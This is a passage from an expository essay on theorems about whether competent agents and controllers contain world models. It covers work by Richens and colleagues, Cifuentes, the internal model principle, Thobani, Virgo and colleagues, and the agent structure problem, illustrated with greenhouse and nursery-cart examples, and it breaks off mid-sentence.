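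The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that its regret, measured as in Nayebi's bets, is at most $\delta$ for every goal up to some depth. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ succeeds at least half as often as the best policy would. The agent doesn't have to satisfy any axioms about preferences, but it does have to be deterministic, which matters.

### Finding where the choice switches

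Suppose a robot cart carries seedlings around a nursery. When it drives up a wet ramp from bay A, it reaches bay B with probability 0.7 and otherwise slides into bay C. An observer who doesn't know this probability can give the cart a composite goal that poses the same kind of bet as in Nayebi's first result. The cart must drive up the ramp ten times, returning to A after each attempt. Before it starts, it flashes its left lamp to commit to reaching B *at most* $k$ times, or its right lamp to commit to reaching B *more than* $k$ times.

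The cart has no influence over how many attempts succeed, so its chances depend on which lamp it flashes first:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ arrivals | Chance of more than $k$ | Best lamp | Lamps allowed if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right | either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left | either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left | left |

The best possible cart switches from right to left at $k = 7$, so the observer estimates 7 out of 10. She needs only the first action that the policy assigns to each goal, so the cart never has to drive up the ramp. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of arrivals, which differs from the average by at most one.

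A cart with $\delta = 0.5$ may flash either lamp at $k = 6$, because the left lamp gives it a chance of 0.35, which is more than half of 0.65. The same is true at $k = 7$. Its switch can therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate will be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives an estimate of the whole transition function, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

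### How large the error can be

Let $p$ be the true probability, $N$ the number of attempts, $X$ the number that succeed, and $k^*$ the smallest $k$ at which the agent goes for "at most $k$". One step earlier it still went for the other alternative. Given the limit on its regret, these two choices imply that

$$P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

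With $\delta = 0.5$, both probabilities are at least a third, so $k^*$ can't be far out in either tail. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality makes this precise. The probability that $X$ is at least $t$ standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same holds below the mean. It follows that $k^*$ is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation of $X$ is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, and dividing by $N$ gives the bound on the estimate $\hat p = k^*/N$:

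$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

(Richens and colleagues write the bound in terms of the goal's depth, which is $2N+1$, because each attempt adds two steps to the sequence and the lamp adds one.)

For the cart with ten attempts and $\delta = 0.5$, the bound is 0.20, twice the worst error in the table. With 1,000 attempts, it falls to 0.02. Even if $\delta$ is 0.9, which means the cart only has to succeed a tenth as often as the best policy, 1,000 attempts give a bound of 0.046.

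Even such an unreliable agent reveals a lot, because over many attempts the wrong choice of lamp nearly always leads to failure. The chance of at most 650 arrivals in 1,000 attempts is less than one in a thousand, so a cart that flashed left for $k = 650$ would fall far short of even a tenth of the best success rate. A cart that does reach a tenth can still fail in many other ways, but it can't flash left for that $k$.

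Rare outcomes are harder to detect. If the cart tips over on one attempt in a thousand, it will most likely not tip over in 100 attempts, and the best cart makes the same choices as it would if tipping over were impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited goals may need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions.

### Goals that end after one step

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all end after the first action, its answers put no limits on any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

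Given a one-step goal, the agent chooses the action most likely to achieve it. If it is asked to be in bay B at the next step and drives up the ramp instead of waiting, we learn only that driving is at least as likely to get it there as waiting. Both actions might succeed 1 percent of the time, or both 99 percent. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any record of choices is compatible with any probability of success from 0 to 1.

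The proof covers goals that the agent either achieves or doesn't. One-step choices can reveal more if they come with a known scale, like the chances in Nayebi's lotteries or the costs in the greenhouse. In the ramp goals, the scale is the number $k$ out of $N$, and the agent's long series of attempts makes it possible to compare $p$ with that scale.

### An experiment with a known model

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell with more training and with deeper goals:

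| Steps of training | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition for any $\delta$ below 1. The procedure still worked, because their regret was low on average.

But each agent was model-based by design. It estimated the transition function from its training data and used that estimate to plan its actions. The recovery procedure had access only to the resulting policy, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedure, but it is no evidence that an agent built without a model must have one.

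The observer probably recovered the agent's own estimates almost perfectly, with the remaining error coming from the estimates themselves. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency over 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average. That is almost exactly the error that remained at the greatest depth.

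### One utility in many environments

The method of looking for a switch comes from an earlier theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which keeps the utility function fixed and changes the environment instead. The environment is represented as a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Such a network also determines what happens if someone sets a variable by force. The agent is told what has changed and must then do well without retraining.

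The original greenhouse fits their setting, because heating has no effect on the weather. Suppose an experimenter covers the sensor and announces that she will force a frost with probability $q$, using a refrigeration unit, and otherwise leave the weather alone. The total probability of frost is $q + (1-q)p$, where $p$ is its natural probability. With the usual costs, heating is better when this total exceeds 0.3. A controller that always does the best thing starts heating when $q$ passes 0.125, and the only natural probability that fits is

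$$p = \frac{0.3 - 0.125}{1 - 0.125} = 0.2.$$

Next she uncovers the sensor and announces that she will force it to read "cold" every night. If frost causes "cold" readings, the forced reading carries no information about frost, so the probability of frost is 0.2 and the heater should stay off. If the readings somehow caused the frost, the probability would be 0.53 and the heater should come on. The controller's response distinguishes these two cases, which a record of past frosts and readings can't do because the same joint probabilities fit both. The wire fails this test because it heats every night, at a cost of 3 instead of 2.

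The theorem generalizes this to all mixtures of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, such as fixing a variable, shifting it or reversing it. If an agent has an optimal policy for every such mixture, those policies together determine the graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never observes. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition as an induction. To keep control of the utility, the agent must account for its causes, then for the causes of those causes, and so on.

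If the agent has some regret, the observer recovers approximate probabilities and may miss weak causal links. When the regret is small, the errors in these probabilities grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximate causal model can find low-regret policies for all these environments.

The theorem has exceptions, but only in finely tuned environments. For instance, if a variable affects only the spread of utility and not its average, changing that variable never changes the best policy. The theorem also excludes agents whose decisions affect the environment, so it does not cover the cart. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to such agents.

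The two theorems concern different knowledge. A transition function lets an agent plan for any goal in the environment as it stands, but it doesn't specify which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. A greenhouse computer could have an exact model of how often frost and "cold" readings occur together, and pursue every goal well, but lack the information it needs to respond correctly when someone tampers with the sensor. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

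### Agents that randomize or cannot see

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomizes and can always see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomizing gives an agent a way to do fairly well without knowing anything. A cart that tossed a fair coin to choose its lamp would succeed half the time on every goal in the table. Since no policy can do better than 1, its regret would never exceed 0.5, and its choices would tell the observer nothing. Cifuentes therefore has to assume that $\delta$ is below 0.5. The observer looks for the point at which the agent's preference between the lamps reverses, and her error is at most

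$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, 1,000 attempts and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is 0.022, compared with 0.016 for a deterministic agent. The difference is small here, but the bound grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0.5.

More strangely, the theorem still holds when states are hidden, even if all the bays look the same to the cart and it never knows where it is. After flashing a lamp, the cart can act at random, and sooner or later it will be in bay A and drive up the ramp. Because the goals have no deadline, random driving succeeds as often as any other way of driving. The cart's success therefore depends only on which lamp it flashes, and to choose the right one, its policy must reflect the probability of getting up the ramp.

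Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive. He explains that it arises because the goals refer to the actual bays, not to what the cart observes, so the cart can achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to observations, a cart to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the ramp. He adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

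The blind cart also shows that the word "learned", which both earlier papers use, can be misleading. The cart could never discover the probability from its own experience, so a designer or a selection process must have built in the right responses. The theorems are about what information a good policy contains, and they apply however that information got there.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals. The composite goal with $k = 7$ has 1,024 alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures in ten attempts. He uses goals with only two alternatives, such as ten arrivals in a row or two failures in a row. For the cart, ten arrivals in a row have a probability of 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027. An optimal cart therefore prefers two failures to ten arrivals, and ten arrivals to three failures. Just these two answers show that $p$ is between about 0.70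 and 0.76. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log N / N$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt N$. (Richens and colleagues had used goals of nearly the same form in their experiment.)

With 1,000 attempts, the probability of arriving every time under these simpler goals is about $10^{-155}$, so nobody could measure the regret by counting successes. The regret is still well defined as a fraction of the best possible success rate.

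### One goal or many

An outside maximizer, as defined at the start, has one utility function and one environment, but the theorems need more variety. Suppose the owner gives the cart only the goal with $k = 7$. An optimal cart flashes its left lamp, and the observer can conclude that $p$ is below about 0.74. A cart that could only flash left and then make the ten attempts would do just as well.

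The variety can come from goals, as in the 2025 theorem, or from changes in the environment, as in the 2024 one. The greenhouse wire faced neither, because its owner never changed the costs and nobody tampered with the sensor. So neither theorem applies to its perfect score under the outside model.

Yet a single utility function can include many goals. Suppose the owner draws a goal at random from a long list every morning, announces it to the cart, and scores the day 1 if the cart achieves it and 0 otherwise. This is one utility function, and the announcement is another observation. The cart's expected utility is its average success rate across the goals on the list. If it can choose its behaviour for each goal separately, a cart with the highest expected utility must be optimal for every goal that can come up, for the same reason that the best greenhouse policy responds optimally to each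 reading. If the list contains the ramp goals, the 2025 theorem applies with $\delta = 0$, and the outside maximizer's policy encodes the transition probabilities.

The theorem requires a limit on regret for every goal it uses, and nearly maximizing expected utility doesn't guarantee that. If the list has 1,000 equally likely goals and the cart is within 0.01 of the highest expected utility, it could still fail completely on ten of them. But the experiment suggests that low average regret is often enough, and Nayebi's bounds are about averages.

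The goals must also require the cart to choose a lamp before it has tried the ramp. If it could make a hundred test runs first, it could start with no information about the ramp and still choose well almost every time. At the start, its policy would contain only a method for collecting the information, which would be in its memory after the test runs. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without an accurate model will need to do some learning during the task. Systems favoured by selection or training may or may not have to choose in advance, depending on their tasks.

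### What the policy contains

Richens and colleagues say they prove only the "existence of a world model encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use". The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" describes the proof better than "need", which could suggest that the agent consults the model.

For the ramp goals, a card inside the cart could list the right-hand lamp for each $k$ from 0 to 6 and the left-hand lamp for each $k$ from 7 to 10. A cart that followed the card would answer perfectly, and the observer would recover 0.7 from its answers. But the cart would not compare the chances of the two alternatives, so it would fail the used-model reading, as the wire does. No such card could cover all goals of a given depth, because by Cifuentes's count the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. However, the proof uses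 only a small selection of them. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, and eleven questions about each would take 22,000 entries, which fit easily in a computer's memory.

This limits one of the paper's broader claims. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations. Richens and colleagues reply that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They have proved this for their setting if it means that a sufficiently general policy must carry as much information as a transition function. But Brooks was also making a claim about how to build agents, and the theorem is compatible with an agent that has no separate model inside it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes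 that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

Still, the result improves on the Good Regulator theorem. Richens and his coauthors point out in both papers that a regulator can satisfy that theorem while doing the same thing in every state. By contrast, a cart that always flashed the same lamp would almost certainly fail at one end of the range of $k$.

The observer also needs to know less than she did for the wire or the lever. To translate "current" as 0.53, she had to know how often frost occurs. To recover 0.7 from the cart, she needs to know only which goals she has set and how the cart responds. If someone dries the ramp and the true probability rises to 0.9, she will still recover 0.7 from the cart's responses until it learns of the change. The recovered number can therefore be wrong about the world because of an error in the cart rather than in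 her translation.

If the cart's answers give 0.7 for a ramp that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the cart may believe 0.7. Richens and colleagues discuss this interpretation. If we assume that an agent has a world model and is nearly optimal *by that model*, the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, however inaccurate. They regard this as a representation theorem with weaker assumptions than Savage's, because the agent needs only a policy, not a preference ordering over all acts, and may plan imperfectly.

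But this version has to assume that the agent has a model, as they say. It also has to assume that the agent cares only about whether it achieves the goal, not how. Suppose a cart's model gives the correct probability of 0.7, but the cart values success with the right lamp three times as much as success with the left. At $k = 7$, it compares 0.62 for left with three times 0.38 for right, so it flashes right. It doesn't switch to left until $k = 8$, so the observer concludes that the cart believes the probability is 0.8.

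## Is the model in the system or in the observer's description?

An observer who recovers 0.7 from the cart's answers can call this the cart's own belief only if she assumes the cart has a model. To justify that assumption, we would have to know what makes part of a cart a model of a ramp. Control theory's answer is the internal model principle, which, unlike most of the theorems so far, is about how a controller is built.

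### An integrator and a draught

Suppose the greenhouse gets a new heater whose output can take any value, and which can also cool. Let $e_t$ be the number of degrees by which the temperature exceeds its target in hour $t$. Each hour, half of any deviation disappears through the walls, the heater adds $h_t$ degrees and a steady draught removes $d$ degrees:

$$e_{t+1} = \tfrac12 e_t + h_t - d.$$

The controller can measure the temperature but not the draught. It might heat in proportion to the shortfall, so that $h_t = -k e_t$. Because it then heats only while the greenhouse is too cold, the temperature settles $d/(\tfrac12 + k)$ degrees below the target. If $d$ is 4 and $k$ is 1, that is 2.7 degrees. A larger $k$ reduces the error, but if $k$ is above 1.5 the temperature swings more and more widely, so it cannot settle within 2 degrees of the target.

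An integrator can. It keeps a running total of past errors and uses the total as its output:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \tfrac14 e_t.$$

The output stops changing only when the error is 0, which by the first equation means $h = d$. The heater ends up supplying exactly 4 degrees, although nothing in the controller measures the draught. If the draught strengthens to 6, the output settles at 6.

In this principle, a model reproduces how a disturbance changes over time. A steady draught obeys $d_{t+1} = d_t$, and once the error is 0 the integrator obeys $h_{t+1} = h_t$. If the draught instead grew by half a degree every hour, the integrator's output would have to grow at the same rate, which it does only if the greenhouse stays 2 degrees too cold. To remove that error, the controller needs a second stored number for the trend. Żak (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle*, works through a similar case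 with a steadily rising target, and shows that having the right model is not enough. Replacing the integrator with a double integrator makes the whole loop unstable. (Using the two together works.)

A heater that always adds 4 degrees would also cancel a draught that removes 4 degrees, but only until the draught changed or the heater aged. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) prove that for a linear controller to keep regulating despite small changes in the system, it needs feedback of the quantity it regulates and a model, inside the feedback loop, of the dynamics of the signals it has to follow or cancel. They published a second paper, *The internal model principle of control theory*, in 1976.

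A model "inside the loop" can be outside the controller. A perfectly insulated greenhouse without a draught stays at whatever temperature it has reached, so a controller that heats in proportion to the shortfall can bring it exactly to a new target. The dynamics required for this are in the greenhouse itself.

The principle also applies to the bacterium that follows sugar. Its internal signal returns to the same baseline at any constant concentration, and *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* reports that Yi and colleagues traced this to an integral feedback loop. The cell therefore contains a model by the engineers' standard, but it models only that the background stays the same. That is much less than biologists seem to mean when they say the cell keeps a model of its surroundings.

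### What the general version assumes

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states the principle without linear equations. Wonham compares the idea to how the young Mark Twain learned to pilot a Mississippi riverboat, steering by the shape of the river in his head. An outside world generates signals, and a controller has to keep the whole system in a set of good states. Wonham assumes that the system eventually reaches these states and stays there, and that the controller receives outside input only when there is an error. Two more conditions ensure that the state of the whole system eventually depends only on the state of the outside world, and that different outside states eventually affect the controller differently.

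Let $\alpha$ be the rule that takes the outside world from one state to the next. Under these assumptions, each outside state $w$ goes with its own controller state $g(w)$, and the controller has a rule $\beta$ of its own such that

$$\beta(g(w)) = g(\alpha(w)).$$

Someone who knew $g$ could run the controller to predict what the outside world will do. In the greenhouse, $w$ is the strength of the draught and $g(w)$ is the output that cancels it.

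Much of this follows from the assumption about errors. Once the error is 0, the controller runs autonomously, so it can stay in step with a changing world only if its own states change in a matching way. A reader commenting on *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation*, a blog post about this version, asks whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. The post's author more or less agrees, but adds that Wonham also claims real controllers meet the assumptions.

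Many controllers do not meet the assumptions of the internal model principle. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that a controller in a noisy environment has to keep reacting to errors to stay within its tolerance, so it never runs on its own. They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that each state of the outside world eventually corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they can still prove that the controller has a model, but it is a model of the whole system, including the controller.

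The Internal Model Principle is very different from a theorem about expected utility. It has no probabilities, and it divides states only into good ones and the rest. If fuel is expensive, the policy with the highest expected utility may leave the greenhouse a degree too cold forever, and then the principle does not apply. It also does not apply to the original greenhouse switch, which faces random frosts and responds to a new reading every night. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* adds that the principle doesn't require the controller to do anything. Its example is two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Their states match at every step, so each clock is a model of the other, but if someone smashed the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock would keep running.

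### A bicycle spring and a rock

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the internal model principle and the Good Regulator theorem both define "internal model" so loosely that systems without a model qualify. He cites psychologists and roboticists who treat the two results as proof that a good controller needs a model. Some of them mean a model that can simulate possible futures, but the theorems establish only that the states of two systems correspond.

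His example for the Good Regulator theorem is a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. This angle is a function of the hole's location, but only because it never changes.

The internal model principle excludes the putter because it requires different outside states to go with different controller states. Thobani's next example is a bicycle's suspension. The outside world is the ground under the front wheel, the controller is the suspension spring, and regulation is perfect when the frame has stopped moving up and down. He stipulates that the ground gradually levels out. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length, so the two match one to one, and he argues that all of Wonham's assumptions hold. But the spring has the right length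 only because the ground is pressing on it at that moment, so nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to predict how the ground will change next.

We could tighten the principle by requiring that the outside world have no effect on the controller during perfect regulation. Thobani replies with a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate every hour. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach for good. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where it stays. No later wave moves the rock, but its radioactivity serves as a clock. Together, the rock's location and the hour determine the wave:

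| Where the rock is | Wave in even hours | Wave in odd hours |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | high | low |
| Seabed | low | high |

We can count the two combinations that go with a high wave as one state of the rock, and the two that go with a low wave as another. The rock then alternates between two states in step with the waves, so it meets even the tightened definition.

Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the rock has a model. First, the rock doesn't use the correspondence for anything. Second, a person couldn't use the correspondence either without some way to tell which of the two states the rock is in, and a list of the clock readings for each state would never end. The second reason seems weak for this rock, since we only need to know whether the hour is even or odd. It is stronger when the waves follow a complicated pattern, because the grouping of the rock's states would then have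 to contain the whole pattern, and the rock would supply only the time and the height of the first wave.

For Thobani, a genuine model needs variables that some agent uses to predict variables in the target system. The agent could be a person or the controller, but it must be able to use the correspondence between the two sets of variables to succeed at its task. He also thinks it matters whether a model can run for a while without input, though he doesn't insist on complete independence.

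The integrator does better by this standard than the spring or the rock. Its stored number corresponds to the strength of the draught, and that number sets the heater. If the thermometer failed and read an error of 0 from then on, the heater would keep supplying 4 degrees, which is correct as long as the draught is steady. It is debatable whether holding a number constant amounts to a prediction. Even if it does, the integrator never compares one action with another, so it would have a genuine model in Thobani's sense without being an inside maximizer on the used-model reading.

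### Beliefs for every regulator

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) allows trivial cases and makes the observer part of the definition, rather than tightening the definition to exclude them. It proves that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that the agent updates consistently as sensor readings arrive.

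In internal state $x$, their agent takes the action $r(x)$, and after a sensor reading $s$ it moves to state $u(x,s)$. The environment is deterministic. If it is in state $y$ and the agent takes action $a$, then $f(y,a)$ gives the environment's next state and the agent's next sensor reading. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of good combinations such that the agent and environment stay in $R$ once they are in it.

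The observer then assigns to each internal state $x$ a set $\psi(x)$ of environment states, which are the ones she takes the agent to consider possible. These beliefs have no probabilities. To check that they are consistent, she starts with every state in $\psi(x)$, works out what the action $r(x)$ would lead to, and keeps only the results that come with the reading $s$. All of these must be among the states that the agent considers possible next:

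$$\{\,y' : f(y, r(x)) = (y', s) \text{ for some } y \in \psi(x)\,\} \subseteq \psi(u(x,s)).$$

The set on the right can be larger than the one on the left, so the agent is allowed to forget things. But it must never rule out a state that the evidence leaves open.

For the proof, let $\psi(x)$ be the set of all $y$ for which $(x,y)$ is in $R$. If the agent is in $x$ and the environment is in one of these states, their next pair of states is also in $R$, because the agent and environment never leave $R$. The environment's next state is therefore in the set that $\psi$ assigns to the agent's next state, as consistency requires. Since $R$ contains only good combinations, the agent's goal is met in every state it considers possible. Conversely, if an observer can assign the agent consistent beliefs that are not all empty and under which the goal is always met, the agent is a good regulator.

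### What a thermostat believes

A thermostat makes a simple test case. Its relay is either on or off. The greenhouse warms by one degree an hour when the relay is on and cools by one degree an hour when it is off. Every hour a sensor reports whether the temperature is now below 20 degrees. The relay turns on if it is and off if it isn't. The goal is to stay between 18 and 21 degrees. The theorem then gives a different interpretation for each choice of $R$, including these three:

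| Choice of $R$ | Temperatures considered possible, relay on | Temperatures considered possible, relay off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 19 | 20 |
| Intermediate | 18, 19 | 20, 21 |
| Largest | 18, 19, 20 | 19, 20, 21 |

Under the intermediate choice, if the relay is off, the temperature is 20 or 21, and an hour later it must be 19 or 20. If the sensor then reads below 20, only 19 remains possible. The relay turns on, and its new set of temperatures includes 19, so the update is consistent.

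The same relay fits all three rows equally well, but not every assignment works. If the observer assigned 20 to "on" and 19 to "off", an hour of heating from 20 would raise the temperature to 21. The relay would then turn off, but 21 would not be in the set assigned to "off".

Virgo and colleagues conclude that a model is "imposed on" a system "from outside" rather than simply being a property of it. The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which $R$ to use. They add that these choices are not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are in the system.

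The attributed model may also be trivial. Suppose the goal in the original greenhouse is only to avoid unheated frosts. A heater that is always on achieves this with a single internal state, so the beliefs attributed to it never change. Under those beliefs, any weather is possible, and the heater meets its goal whatever the weather. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which they contrast with a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in. They think we should take the interpretation seriously only when the agent and its environment are closely intertwined, as they are in the detective's case, but they don't yet have a measure of this.

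With the same goal, the greenhouse switch is not a good regulator, because its sensor will sooner or later miss a frost. The theorem therefore covers the permanent heater, which loses 3 a night, but not the switch, which loses only 1.22 a night on average and maximizes expected utility under the God's-eye model. Virgo and colleagues write that it is not obvious how to extend their result to random systems.

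Baltieri and colleagues, the same four researchers, had already connected such interpretations with the internal model principle by proving that any model in the principle's sense gives rise to beliefs that update consistently. When the integrator's output has settled at 4, for example, the observer can say that the integrator considers possible only the states in which the draught is 4. These beliefs are unusually simple, because the sets of states considered possible for different controller states never overlap and new observations don't affect the update. The thermostat's beliefs are of a more general kind because they depend on its readings.

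### Stance or mechanism?

Virgo and colleagues' approach goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really is a believer, and that we needn't look for anything further inside it. McGregor and others try to make this idea mathematically precise in their work on "as-if agency".

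On the rival view, whether a system has a model depends on its internal mechanism. Thobani's requirement that the controller use its model fits this view, since two devices could behave identically while only one uses a model. The doorstop also seems to support it, because a definition of belief that includes doorstops is flawed. A follower of Dennett can reply that treating a doorstop as a believer doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, so the doorstop fails his test even though a consistent interpretation exists. But how much attributing beliefs helps depends on who is predicting, since an observer with the complete outside model could predict what a detective will do without mentioning beliefs.

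A better argument for the mechanism view is that hidden differences matter when someone interferes with a system. The two greenhouse computers with priors of 0.2 and 0.5 behaved identically until somebody corrected their priors. Defenders of Dennett's view could count the response to such a correction as more behaviour for the intentional stance to predict. A good interpretation would then have to fit what happens when someone alters the system's parts, which would bring the two views much closer. Virgo and colleagues' theorem assigns beliefs to internal states, but it requires those beliefs to fit only the system's normal operation.

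If being interpretable as having a model is enough to have one, then success at a regulation task does imply a model inside the system, and the outside model can serve as that model. But the theorem works in both directions, so saying that the thermostat has such beliefs adds nothing to saying that it can keep the temperature between 18 and 21 degrees. Suppose the heating element burns out and the greenhouse cools to 5 degrees. The sensor keeps reporting "below 20" and the relay stays on. Under the intermediate interpretation, the thermostat's beliefs still allow only 18 and 19 degrees, and every update is consistent.

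If having a model is a fact about mechanism, success doesn't settle whether a system has one, and somebody has to examine its mechanism. One useful experiment is to disconnect the controller from its sensor. The integrator goes on cancelling a steady draught. The thermostat's relay stays in its last position, and within a few hours the greenhouse is too hot or too cold.

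## If a system contains a model, does it use it to maximize the same utility?

A controller that contains a model could still fail to be an inside maximizer with the observer's utility in three ways. The model may have no effect on what the controller does, like a memory chip that holds the right probability of frost but isn't connected to the heater. The model may affect the action without the controller comparing its options, as with the three-position lever. Or the controller may compare its options correctly but use a different utility function, like the computer whose installer entered the wrong cost of heating.

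### Does agent-like behaviour need agent-like architecture?

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, which is roughly a world model, a way of planning with it, and a representation of what the system values. The web page *Agent structure problem* calls the claim that it does a "pre-formal conjecture".

On a broad version of the question, the architecture counts whether it is in the system or in the system's history. An engineer's lookup table is then no counterexample, because the engineer did the planning. But the nursery chain found the same wiring by trial and error, so we would have to count its yearly rewiring as planning too. If "search" means any process that tries variants and keeps the best, and "world model" means anything correlated with the world, the answer is probably yes, but we learn nothing about the controller itself.

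Wentworth's version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* is about the system itself. It requires a world model and a search process behind narrow interfaces, but the separation only has to be statistical. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in someone's brain may bypass the interface, but it carries no information. The conclusion is only that the probability of a system having this structure should approach 1 as systems get larger or the selection behind them gets stronger. A theorem of this kind could hardly be stronger, because selection for behaviour can always produce some odd device that does equally well without the structure.

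None of the theorems so far shows that a system containing a model uses it to maximize the same utility. They all assume a condition on performance, such as low regret or the absence of dominated choices, and derive how a system must act, or at most what it must remember, to meet it. Because the condition doesn't specify a mechanism, the theorems don't establish one. A theorem about internal structure would probably have to start from a process that produces systems, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, and show that most of the resulting systems use a model this way.

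Wentworth expects people to claim a disproof from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He replies that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. He argues that a proof may use any framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all of them. In the comments he adds that if someone found a counterexample, he might well conclude that his statement of the problem had left something out. That position is reasonable for a conjecture nobody has made precise, but it makes the conjecture very hard to refute.

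### Filtering out everything else

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which came out of a research camp in early 2024, sketches what a theorem might look like. Take a large class of policies, each with a definite internal structure, and a varied class of environments. Run every policy in every environment for $T$ steps, and keep the policies whose performance is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal. Lookup tables can pass this test, so also discard any policy whose description is longer than $L$. (If $L$ were shorter than the description of a real agent, there might be nothing good left.) Now suppose we could measure a policy's degree of agent structure on a scale from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hope is to find a function $f$ such that every remaining policy $\pi$ satisfies

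$$\text{structure}(\pi) \ge f(T, \varepsilon, L),$$

where $f$ rises towards 1 as the runs get longer and the two limits get tighter.

The post says that this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined. It also allows that a family of policies might perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure.

The limit on length works only if the class of environments is varied. In the greenhouse it has the opposite effect, because a description of the wire is shorter than any program that multiplies probabilities by costs. The post itself gives the example of a maze without loops, where keeping to the left wall always leads to the exit.

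### Why selection might favour separate parts

Wentworth's main argument for a positive answer is that choices made on the spot can use data about the current environment. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, he measures choosing in bits, one for each time we have to halve the set of candidate policies. If there are 1,024 policies and a different one is best in each valley, finding the right one takes ten bits. An electrician who doesn't know which valley the controller will end up in can't supply those bits, so the controller has to get them from its own readings.

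This is a good argument that the controller must respond to data, but it doesn't follow that the controller must evaluate its options. The integrator finds the right heater output for a draught of any strength by adding up errors. Wentworth calls a full formalization of the argument a promising research direction, and says the Gooder Regulator theorem captures only part of it.

Wentworth's other arguments are about modularity in general. Organisms consist of parts that keep working when moved. For example, biologists can swap a bacterium's receptor circuits so that it follows a different chemical, which is a little like giving a search process a new goal. In simulations, modular systems evolve when their goals vary in a modular way, but Wentworth knew of no general theorem behind this. The commenter Charlie Steiner suggested that evolution might favour modular bodies for nearly the opposite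 reason, because they let a small mutation make a large change, such as an extra body segment, that isn't automatically harmful.

Wentworth also argues that selection finds broad peaks, meaning designs that most small changes don't ruin, and that broad peaks tend to be modular. One of his reasons is that if a module has many internal parameters and a narrow interface, many changes to the parameters will leave the interface as it was. That seems plausible. His calculation is less convincing. For two parameters, he measures the width of a peak by the determinant

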